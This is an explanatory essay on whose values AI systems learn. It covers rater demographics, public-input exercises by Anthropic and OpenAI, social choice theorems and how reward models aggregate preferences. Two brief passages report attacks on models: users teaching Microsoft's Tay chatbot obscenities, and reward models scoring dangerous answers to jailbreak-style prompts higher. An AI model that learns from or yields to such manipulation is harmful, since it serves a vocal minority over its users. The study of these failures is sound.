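Designers who don't want to impose their own ethics sometimes propose that an AI system follow the values of society as a whole. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, objects that society has no single set of values. What the system learns depends on three decisions: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those people value) and aggregation (how to combine the results).

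A driverless car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers will probably hurry, because they want to arrive quickly and other people bear most of the pollution. In one study that Baum cites, such cars' energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on how they were programmed, so across millions of cars it matters a lot whether people outside the car have standing. Even with a single passenger, the result depends on how her values are measured. If she is an environmentalist who drives fast, a system that watches her drive will go fast, while one that asks her how people ought to drive will go slower.

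Baum argues that designers can't leave these three decisions to the AI. A system needs a list of whose opinions to collect before it can find out who society thinks should count. Democracies face the same difficulty when they extend the vote. Women in the United States and elsewhere first gained it because men voted to give it to them. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, adds that appealing to society's values to make the three decisions would be circular, since the decisions determine what those values turn out to be. Prasad calls this the "democratic imposition problem".

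Even so, some starting points are fairer than others. A designer imposes a procedure whether she polls her friends or draws names at random from all adults, but people who disagree about almost everything else could accept the random draw. A flawed starting point can also correct itself, as the all-male electorates eventually did. Designers could check how much the starting point matters by starting from several groups and comparing whom each would add. If the old and the young, or the rich and the poor, would all give 16-year-olds a say, it hardly matters which group the designers asked first. The check doesn't help people whom every starting group would exclude.

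Baum concedes that a social procedure can reduce how far designers impose their own views. He thinks this gives the approach only weak support, but the reduction could be large, because someone who decides only who votes usually has less control over the result than someone who writes the rules herself. His argument works best against designers who say they have made no ethical choices.

### Hard cases of standing

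About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and elections normally exclude them. Baum points out that excluding them could bias the result, because young people tend to hold different views on some questions, such as gay rights. Parents may speak for their children but will sometimes express their own values instead. Looking after children's interests is different from asking what they value. In December 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Such rules can protect teenagers even if no teenager helped write them.

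Future people can't take part, so someone has to speak for them. Designers could rely on how much people today care about the future, but estimates of that vary widely. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which people discounted later gains and losses at rates from −6% a year to infinity. At −6%, a harm 50 years away would count about 22 times as much as the same harm today. At 5% it would count about 9% as much, and at an infinite rate it would not count at all. If future people had standing of their own, they might be numerous enough to outvote everyone now alive. AI systems would also outvote everyone now alive if they had standing, since anyone could copy them by the million.

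Animals can't fill in a questionnaire. Researchers can watch a cow's behaviour or scan its brain, but they have to guess what the results mean. Baum imagines robots that manage livestock and learn values only from people. These robots could continue the cruelty of factory farming, or make it worse if they learned from managers and replaced farmhands who felt some sympathy. If the animals had standing too, the robots might find kinder methods that cost nothing, or they might conclude that the herd should be freed. A designer who doubts that cows have values could still count their suffering. She would then be adding an attribute to the model rather than a voter, much as the kidney researchers might have added years of life.

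Designers could deny standing to people who enjoy hurting others, much as some democracies bar convicted criminals from voting. But somebody would have to decide who those people are, and Baum notes how much ideas of madness have changed over the centuries. John Harsanyi suggested excluding cruel preferences instead of people, so that a sadist's wish to see others suffer would count for nothing, but his views on unrelated matters, such as parking, would count as much as anyone's. This is more precise and harder to abuse, though someone still has to draw the line between malice and, say, a wish to see criminals punished.

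Whoever controls the rule on standing, which decides whose values count, can use it against opponents. Baum's later paper lists ways to do this, such as giving standing only to allies. In the paper's most extreme case, a system follows the values of everyone currently alive, and someone changes those values by killing the people who disagree with him. Nothing in the procedure would count against this, so designers need an ethical standard from outside the procedure.

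### The people who supply the data

In practice, developers have mostly counted the values of the people they hired. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI were unusually open about this in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, roughly nine in ten had a degree, and none was over 64.

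The paper named other people whose preferences had shaped the model. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions about difficult cases. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whose own users might have wanted something else. The first of those customers had come partly from OpenAI employees' networks. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but most comparisons were judged by only one contractor, so the data did not show who would have disagreed.

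Users can also supply the data, and those who take part most then have the most influence. Baum's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it. A vocal minority soon taught it to produce obscenities that many others did not want.

Developers now publish much more about how they want their models to behave, but not about who rated the models' answers during training. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, find little transparency about how companies train on human preferences. The Model Spec is public and detailed, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the spec describes the intended behaviour and leaves out the training recipe, so readers can't learn from it who the raters were.

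Some developers have also replaced part of the human rating with ratings by a model. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, has a model compare answers against a list of principles. This shifts influence from the contractors to the people who write the principles. Anthropic's 2023 list drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on rules from other AI laboratories. To represent people outside the West, it included an instruction to prefer whichever answer a non-Western audience would be least likely to find offensive. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticise this for reducing many perspectives to a prompt. The model had to infer what such an audience would think from text that other people had written.

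### Comparing a model's answers with surveys

Another way to find out whose values a model reflects is to give it an opinion survey. Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), using 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. For each question, they compared the probability a model assigned to each answer with the share of respondents who chose it.

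To turn the comparison into a score, they measured how much of the model's probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to match the public. They divided this distance by the largest possible one and subtracted the result from 1. The score is 1 when the model matches the public exactly, and 0 when the model always picks one end of the scale and everyone else picks the other.

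Suppose that half of a population lives in the city, where 90% favour a policy, and half lives in the countryside, where 30% do. The population as a whole then splits 60 to 40 in favour. The table shows how three models would score.

| How the model answers | Score against everyone | Score against the city | Score against the countryside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in favour | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| In favour 60% of the time | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
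| Tosses a coin | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The model that always gives the majority answer scores 0.6, although it never expresses the view of the other 40%. Its overall score also doesn't show how much better it matches the city than the countryside. The coin-tosser scores higher, although its answers are random and reflect no view. A high score therefore means only that a model's spread of answers is similar to people's, not that the model represents anybody's values. Such scores may also be unreliable for separate reasons.

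Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The models' opinions differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Training on human feedback moved OpenAI's models towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. The groups whose opinions the models matched worst included people over 65 and widowed people. These results fit the InstructGPT survey, which found that the contractors were mostly graduates and all under 65. They don't prove that the contractors were the cause, because the instructions, the prompts and the rest of the training also changed.

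Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries in 2023, using 2,556 questions from two international surveys. By default, an Anthropic model gave answers closest to those of people in the United States and in some European and South American countries. When asked to answer as someone from a particular country, it gave answers closer to that country's, but they sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably make its answers more like those of people who speak the language. Developers have long since replaced all the models in these two studies, so the results show how representation can fail but do not measure current models.

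Part of the problem comes from the training that developers use to turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) found that this training makes models worse at reproducing the spread of human opinion. Models without it are better at matching the spread but worse at following instructions. Sorensen developed a further training method that improved both abilities.

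In the same dissertation, Sorensen grouped raters by the values that seemed to explain their judgements. These groups predicted individual judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups did. A developer who relies on demographic categories could therefore recruit raters in the right proportions by age, sex and income and still miss the most important disagreements. Demographic quotas still help avoid leaving people out, because a recruiter can check someone's age before knowing their values.

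### Asking people what they want from AI

A model that matched the public's opinions perfectly might still not be what the public wants. Someone who opposes a tax may want a chatbot to explain the tax neutrally rather than oppose it as often as the public does. Researchers have therefore also asked people how AI systems should behave.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues created PRISM, one of the broadest of these datasets, in 2024. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, and they included census-matched samples of the British and American populations. The participants filled in a survey and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, choosing their own topics and rating the answers. But they were all English-speaking online crowdworkers, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that PRISM covers little of the Global South.

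Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed answers to one survey question that asked participants to tell an AI model, in two to five sentences, how it should always behave. They sorted the answers using the list of values that Shen and colleagues had adapted from Schwartz. The list didn't cover a machine acting like a human being or trying to form relationships, so Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale added an entry for each. They counted a value only when a participant brought it up.

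| Value | Asked for it | Mixed or unclear | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Restrictions on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of participants requested, and nobody opposed it. But participants meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus with sources, others wanted to hear every side and decide for themselves, and others wanted unpopular truths without "political correctness". People disagreed openly about human-like behaviour. Some wanted a virtual friend, while others found the idea creepy or feared that it would replace human relationships. Many requests also came with conditions, such as never sounding human unless the user asks.

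Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture all this. Their evidence is stronger on human-like behaviour than on truthfulness. A single answer can cite experts, set out several positions and admit uncertainty, which would satisfy most of the people who asked for truth, but not everyone. In one PRISM conversation, a participant dismissed accurate answers about Covid vaccine safety as propaganda.

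The counts are rough. Two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49. Participants wrote whatever came to mind in about 40 words, so someone who didn't mention privacy may well care about it. The paper also suggests that training on preferences may make models less truthful, because people sometimes choose answers with more mistakes in them. That could be right, but only two such choices turned up in a sample of 50 conversations.

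The data also allow a rough estimate of how much the make-up of a rater pool matters. In the whole sample, 23% of participants asked for warmth and friendliness, and men were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to do so than other participants. Raising the male share of a pool from 50% to 80% would therefore lower the share asking for warmth by only about 4 points (0.3 × 12.5). On this question, a skewed pool would distort the total less than a simple majority vote, which would ignore the minority who asked for warmth. The analysis was exploratory, and other characteristics or questions could show larger differences.

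A better sample of raters also doesn't help if none of the answers they can choose from reflects their values. In 2025, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. When a developer asks one model for several answers to compare, the answers usually reflect similar values. Suppose someone asks whether to move abroad for a job or stay near their parents, and every answer encourages them to follow their ambitions. A rater who puts family first can only choose between wordings of advice she disagrees with, so a reward model can't learn her view from her choice.

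To fix this, the researchers prompted the model to give deliberately varied answers. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in the same five countries. The varied answers helped training methods learn preferences that differ between people. But the researchers had to decide which differences to look for, and they tested the older methods on two dimensions from cross-cultural research on values. A disagreement would still be missing if the researchers did not anticipate it and the model did not produce answers that reflected it.

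### Public input on a company's rules

No one has to change a product because of a research dataset. Anthropic and OpenAI have each gone further by asking members of the public about the rules for their own models.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic project in which about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region, voted online on possible rules for a chatbot. The organisers supplied some initial rules, and participants could add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team removed duplicate and unsuitable statements and kept those with broad support across groups that voted differently. About half of the concepts in the resulting public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public constitution emphasised objectivity and accessibility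 more, and its rules more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

The team then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two were about equally capable and helpful, and the public model showed less social bias on a standard test. But because the team kept only widely supported rules, the public constitution did not address one of the deepest disagreements the project had found. Participants had proposed both that the AI should put the common good before individual rights and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Both rules split the groups, so the team included neither.

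The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic did not adopt the whole document. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI's exercise reached more countries but gave participants less control. The company ran pilot studies, which it mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025). It then recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, according to its *Collective alignment* (2025). About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Participants did not read the Model Spec. Each was shown between 5 and 20 prompts, which OpenAI had written with a model's help, then ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the rankings.

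To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the document. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. If agreement here means putting two answers in the same order, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model learned about people's preferences in that training rather than from the text of the Model Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

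Researchers and models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. The participants did not see the proposals. *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary of the announcement by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that one accepted change clarified that political content aimed at a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic, party or politician. It also reports that OpenAI rejected a proposal to allow more closely tailored political messages and deferred one to allow erotica for adults, although many participants had supported both. According to the release notes, an updated Model Spec in September 2025 included improvements based on the exercise.

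A refusal does not necessarily prove that the consultation was for show. Participants considered each prompt in isolation, and a persuasive message that is harmless when one person asks for it could be harmful if a campaign generates millions. OpenAI had reasons to consider effects that its participants never saw. But the participants could have considered those effects too, if someone had told them and given them time to discuss the matter. OpenAI lists the lack of such deliberation among the study's limitations.

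A summary can lose disagreements even after people have explained themselves. In a follow-up, *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published the criteria that the same participants had used to judge the answers. One prompt came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. On average, participants approved both of stating a clear moral objection and of keeping a neutral tone without scolding. The full dataset contains both criteria, but the shorter version, which keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, contains neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in the pool.

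They also tested whether the criteria could predict people's preferences between new answers. Of the 982 people in this test, 297 had not taken part before. People preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about three quarters of the pairs. Criteria from a crowd can therefore predict its average ranking fairly well while often being wrong about an individual member's preferences.

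### Who decides on the current documents

OpenAI last updated the Model Spec in August 2026, according to its release notes from that month. Dozens of employees have written parts of the document, anyone at the company can comment or propose changes, and a group from across the company approves the final text. Public feedback is one source of changes, alongside problems that staff notice, new products and new safety policies. In a post on training models to have beneficial traits, OpenAI researchers wrote that deciding which values AI should embody "requires societal deliberation and collective input".

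In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons behind its guidance. Anthropic's staff wrote most of it, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Those models could therefore influence the values of their successors, but neither they nor people outside the company had a vote on the text.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
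|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Employees from many departments | Mainly a small group of employees |
| Whom the company consults | Users, critics and the participants in its public exercises | Outside experts and earlier Claude models |
| Who approves it | People from across the company | The company |

Both companies publish their documents, so outsiders can at least criticise particular rules. The Model Spec ranks its rules, from hard rules that no user can override down to defaults that apply until a user asks for something else. But when OpenAI invited public input, it said it was less likely to accept changes to higher-ranked rules. The public therefore had the most influence over the defaults, which users could already change for themselves.

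Letting users change those settings represents their values more directly than any survey could. A person who wants blunt criticism and another who wants encouragement can each get what they want, and no one needs to average their preferences. But users, like the passengers in Baum's car, are not the only people affected. The voters who would receive a tailored political message have no part in the conversation that produces it, so their interests depend on the hard rules and the people who write them.

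## Can the values of people who disagree be combined?

The third of Seth Baum's decisions is aggregation, the rule that combines several people's values into one result. Even if the housing office has heard from everyone it should and measured their views perfectly, some people may want priority for the sick and others for families. The office still needs a rule for combining these views, and different rules can produce different lists from the same views. Two theorems from economics limit the choice. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem seems to show that no acceptable rule exists, while John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem seems to show that only one does.

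### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three officials rank three policies: priority for the sick, priority for families, and priority for those who have waited longest. The first official ranks them in that order. The second puts families first, waiting time second and the sick third. The third puts waiting time first, the sick second and families third. Two of the three rank the sick above families, two rank families above waiting time, and two rank waiting time above the sick. The majority's preferences are therefore circular, although each official's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

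Arrow asked whether any other rule does better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he looked for a rule that turns people's rankings into one collective ranking and meets five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- Its result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
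- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Many familiar voting methods break the last condition, which he called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. One is the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. The table applies the Borda count to five people.

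| | Three people's ballots | Two people's ballots | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere votes | A, B, C | B, C, A | 6 | **7** | 2 |
| The two think less of C | A, B, C | B, A, C | **8** | 7 | 0 |
| The three vote tactically | A, C, B | B, C, A | **6** | 4 | 5 |

With sincere votes, B wins, even though a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C. In the second row, two people have changed their minds about C, and this alone makes A the winner. In the third, A's supporters make A win by pretending to think B is the worst option.

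Arrow's rule can use only rankings, so it can't take account of how strongly anyone feels. He chose this restriction because it "seems to make no sense", he wrote, to add one person's utility to another's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries can measure each person's utility on an interval scale, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds unless the rule can also compare utilities between people.

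### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem has two main conditions. The first is that each person's evaluations and the overall moral evaluation satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The second is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains why these conditions make overall value a weighted sum of individual utilities.

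The core of the argument needs only two people and a coin. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate the worst available flat at 0 and the best at 1. The office is considering a flat that Ana rates at 0.6 for her and one that Ben rates at 0.5 for him. Compare two ways of using the coin:

1. On heads, both get the flats under consideration. On tails, both get the worst flat.
2. On heads, Ana gets her flat and Ben gets the worst. On tails, Ben gets his flat and Ana gets the worst.

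Ana has an even chance of her flat either way, and Ben has an even chance of his. The two lotteries are equally good for each of them, so they must be equally good overall. If both people getting the worst flat counts as zero, it follows that

value(both get their flats) = value(only Ana does) + value(only Ben does)

When Ben's flat stays the same, the overall value has to follow Ana's utility, so housing only Ana has value 0.6w, where w is some weight. Likewise, housing only Ben has value 0.5v, where v is another weight. The total is 0.6w + 0.5v, and the same reasoning extends to any number of people.

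The theorem shows that such weights exist but not what they are. To find w, the office must decide how good it is for Ana to have the best flat while Ben has the worst. Suppose the move from worst to best would take Ana out of a damp basement but only give Ben a balcony. Equal weights would treat those improvements as equally large. Choosing the weights therefore requires the comparison between persons that Arrow refused to make, and the office has to make it on other grounds, such as the psychological estimates that Harsanyi favoured.

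Critics have attacked both the conditions and the conclusion. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying expected utility to the overall evaluation. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either is equally good, and expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin is no better than picking one. Many people think the coin is better because it gives both patients a chance. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen accepted the mathematics but thought it had little relevance to utilitarian ethics. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but the numbers in the theorem represent preferences among lotteries. Treating them as measures of well-being requires a further argument.

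The two theorems are compatible. Arrow wanted a rule that could handle any set of rankings. Harsanyi took one group of people with fixed preferences, assumed that a coherent overall evaluation of their prospects exists, and worked out its form.

### What pooled comparisons compute

Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback rarely choose an aggregation rule, but the training applies one anyway. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effect of "hidden context", which is anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is. They proved that a reward model trained on such data with the usual Bradley–Terry formula ranks responses by Borda count, which here means a response's average chance of winning a comparison against the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data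 and that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared.

An example with two responses, A and B, shows what this leaves out. Suppose 60% of people rate A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 40% rate A at 0 and B at 1. Assume that these ratings are comparable between people.

| | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Average rating | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 60% |
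| Response B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 | 40% |

Almost everyone would be happy with B, and its average rating is far higher than A's. But if people always pick the response they rate higher, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores A higher. The comparisons don't record how strongly anyone feels, so the data would look the same if the majority loved A and the minority barely minded it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the realistic example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise American school students on applying to college. The company asks users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, which help students from poor families. Most users are well off and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This saves the majority a little time but may keep a poorer student from going to college.

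Pooling does less harm when people's disagreements resemble random noise. If individual ratings scatter around the average in the same way for every response, the reward model ranks responses by their average ratings. The ranking goes wrong when some responses are more divisive than others, as A is in the example. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of the averages from error-free comparisons of this kind.

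Mistakes can help. Under the noisy rationality described earlier, people often choose against a weak preference but rarely against a strong one, so the data contain some information about strength. If β, which describes how reliably people choose, is 10, the majority pick A only 73% of the time, while the minority pick B almost every time. A then wins 44% of comparisons, and the reward model correctly scores B higher. If β is 20, the majority pick A 88% of the time, and A again scores higher.

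### How much average utility can go missing

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) used this model of noisy choice, with utilities from 0 to 1, to measure how much average utility a method could lose. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the method could deliver only half of the best achievable average.

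They proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is close to β/2 when β is large. The proof uses a minority with a lot at stake. Suppose β is 5 and there are many possible responses. One of them is special. About 20% of people rate it at 1 and everything else at 0, while the remaining 80% rate it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority's strong, reliable preference then exactly balances the majority's weak, unreliable one, so every comparison between any two responses splits 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, against 0.08 for the others, but nothing in the data shows which one it is.

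Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. Ordinary training with a reward model has a weaker guarantee. The table shows the bounds as the share of the best average utility that each method guarantees, given unlimited data and no restriction on how far the language model can change.

| β | Chance of picking a response rated 1 over one rated 0 | Nash learning | Reward model |
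|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% | at least 85% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | at least 16% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | at least 4% |

The figures for the reward model come from a bound that may be too pessimistic, but Gölz and colleagues proved that the reward model's worst case is worse than Nash learning's. For large β, the reward model's distortion is at least about β, which is twice the minimum.

The usual penalty for moving a language model too far from its original behaviour can make the reward model's worst case much worse. Suppose the language model can produce two responses, but raters mostly compare responses with a third, excellent one that it almost never produces. The reward model will fit those comparisons well and may rank the first two wrongly. With this penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, while the limit for Nash learning stays the same.

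These are worst cases, and Nash learning doesn't solve the earlier example, because with two responses and error-free choices it picks the majority's favourite, A. A more promising remedy is to collect several comparisons from each person and record which ones came from the same person. The proof that no method can do better covers only one comparison per person, and a method that used these links might detect that the same 20% of people always choose the special response.

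### Rules that treat disagreement differently

MaxMin-RLHF, a method Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, trains a reward model for each group, and then makes the lowest group's score as high as possible. This favours whichever group would otherwise do worst, much as Rawls's theory of justice does. But Bradley–Terry scores have no true zero, so if one group's reward model gives a score of 2 and another's gives 3, developers can't tell which group is worse off. They first have to put the scores on a common scale, which requires comparing how well off different people are.

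*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* adapts only the sorting step. The paper applies it to 388 Swiss train travellers, who had each made nine choices between two routes. A single set of weights, almost entirely on comfort, matched 80.7% of their choices, and three sets matched 84.5%. About 262 travellers put comfort first, 88 mainly wanted speed, and 38 mainly wanted a low price. More groups would fit the choices better but would differ less from one another, so the researchers balance the two. The result describes the disagreement but doesn't settle it. A route planner could offer a setting for each group, but a railway with one timetable would still have to weigh low prices for 38 people against comfort for 262.

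A personal reward model goes further and gives each user the response that suits her. If half of users want one response and half want another, any single response satisfies only half of them, while personal responses satisfy everyone. But a person's preferences are hard to learn from very few comparisons. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead tailor responses to groups that a system can already recognise, for example from a user's settings. Someone may belong to several groups at once, and their method gives every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. In the group that did worst, distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. When group membership is unrelated to preferences, the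 method can't guarantee anything better than Nash learning does.

Sara Fish and colleagues introduced generative social choice in 2023. A language model reads people's opinions and writes new statements that many of them might accept, and the procedure then selects a short list that represents groups in proportion to their size. With 100 people and five statements, any 20 who have enough in common are entitled to a statement that at least some of them find acceptable. Twenty people with unrelated complaints have no such claim, so the method favours large, united groups.

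In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers in a single response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that people consider acceptable in public debate. A steerable model can answer from whichever perspective the user asks for. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in the population do, which is useful for simulating a survey but less useful for giving advice, because a user who asks once gets one view at random.

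In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Jonathan Stray (2025) proposes a rule of "maximum equal approval" for chatbots that answer questions about politics. Under this rule, a response should win the approval of as many people as possible on each side, with the same percentage approving on both. He rejects the simpler idea that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's mind, because a model trained that way might hide good arguments or lie to keep people's views as they were.

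Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the rule on 20 divisive American issues. They showed 7,434 people responses from leading models, asked how much they approved, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. People on different sides of an issue often liked the same response. The table gives average approval for GPT-5.4 under four different sets of instructions.

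| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced, two-paragraph response came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of issues, and on average each side approved of it only slightly less than of a response that argued its own case. The gap was larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced response than for one that took their side. One participant objected to the whole format, writing, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

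Someone still has to decide what the sides are. Stray and colleagues chose one survey question for each issue and divided people by their answers. They also limited themselves to disputes about values, since a response that gave equal room to both sides of a settled factual question could mislead people. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, but that approximations are worth pursuing. Maximum equal approval is one such approximation, because it measures whether people accept a response rather than whether the response is free of viewpoint.

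Applying several of these rules to the 60–40 example shows whom each one favours.

| Rule | Response | Majority's rating | Minority's rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons | A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Match the spread of opinion | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Highest average | B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Protect the worst-off group | B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Maximum equal approval (using ratings as approval) | B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
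| Personal responses | A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the rules agree on B, but only because the minority is large. If the minority were only 1% of people, the highest-average rule would select A, which would average 0.99 to B's 0.90. Protecting the worst-off group and equalising approval would still select B, even if the other 99% rated it at only 0.1. Stray and colleagues note that designers could instead make approval proportional to the size of each side. Personal responses do best in every version, but they are possible only when people don't all have to receive the same response.

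### Combining people and combining considerations

Members of a group can disagree about a decision because they weigh the same considerations differently or because they see different considerations as relevant. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish two tasks that can be confused in such cases. Moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on a decision, such as dignity and free expression. Social aggregation combines the judgements of different people.

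Their example is a moderation system that must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a photograph from the Vietnam War. The picture is historically important and in the public domain, but it shows a real person, who is still alive, as a naked and suffering child. A system that counts the considerations for each option would keep the post, by two to one. A system that treats any serious objection as a veto might find both options unacceptable. Choosing between these methods raises the problem of how to trade off unlike values, which even one person deciding alone faces.

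If a platform tries to avoid that problem by following the majority of people's verdicts, the result can depend on which task comes first. Suppose three moderators agree that the picture should stay only if it is historically important and showing it respects the woman's dignity.

| | Important? | Respects her dignity? | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First moderator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second moderator | Yes | No | No |
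| Third moderator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The platform removes the picture if it combines the moderators' verdicts, but keeps it if it first combines their views on each consideration and then applies the rule they all accept. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can also happen to a panel of judges. The platform can't avoid the paradox by deferring to the moderators, since they agree on the rule and have given all their opinions. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that social aggregation moves the moral choices, often to where they are harder to see.

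Reward models are often trained to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's separate comparisons of the two, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the dangerous answer higher 3.7% of the time. A model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time, because the dangerous answers were usually more "helpful". The researchers then trained a model that estimated a range of scores for each response, and judged the response by the bottom of its range, so that disagreement in the data counted against a response instead of being averaged away. This cut the rate to 13.4%, with a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

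Baum and Slavkovik also point out that some decisions shouldn't be combined at all. Someone who objects to nudity may want her own phone to block such pictures, whatever other users think. Sen stated this idea formally in 1970, as a condition that each person should have the final say on some matters. He proved that even this modest liberty can conflict with the requirement to respect unanimous preferences. Designers therefore must decide which choices belong to one person before they choose a rule for the rest.

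### Whether the theorems matter in practice

Arrow's theorem is only partly an obstacle in practice. His first condition requires a rule to cope with every conceivable set of rankings, and real opinions have more structure. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting never produces a cycle if the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options closer to her own favourite. Disagreements about how blunt or how cautious a chatbot should be may well fit this pattern, but disagreements about many issues at once often don't. In Stray and colleagues' data, people's positions on trade unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to whether they were liberal or conservative, so no single line captured their politics.

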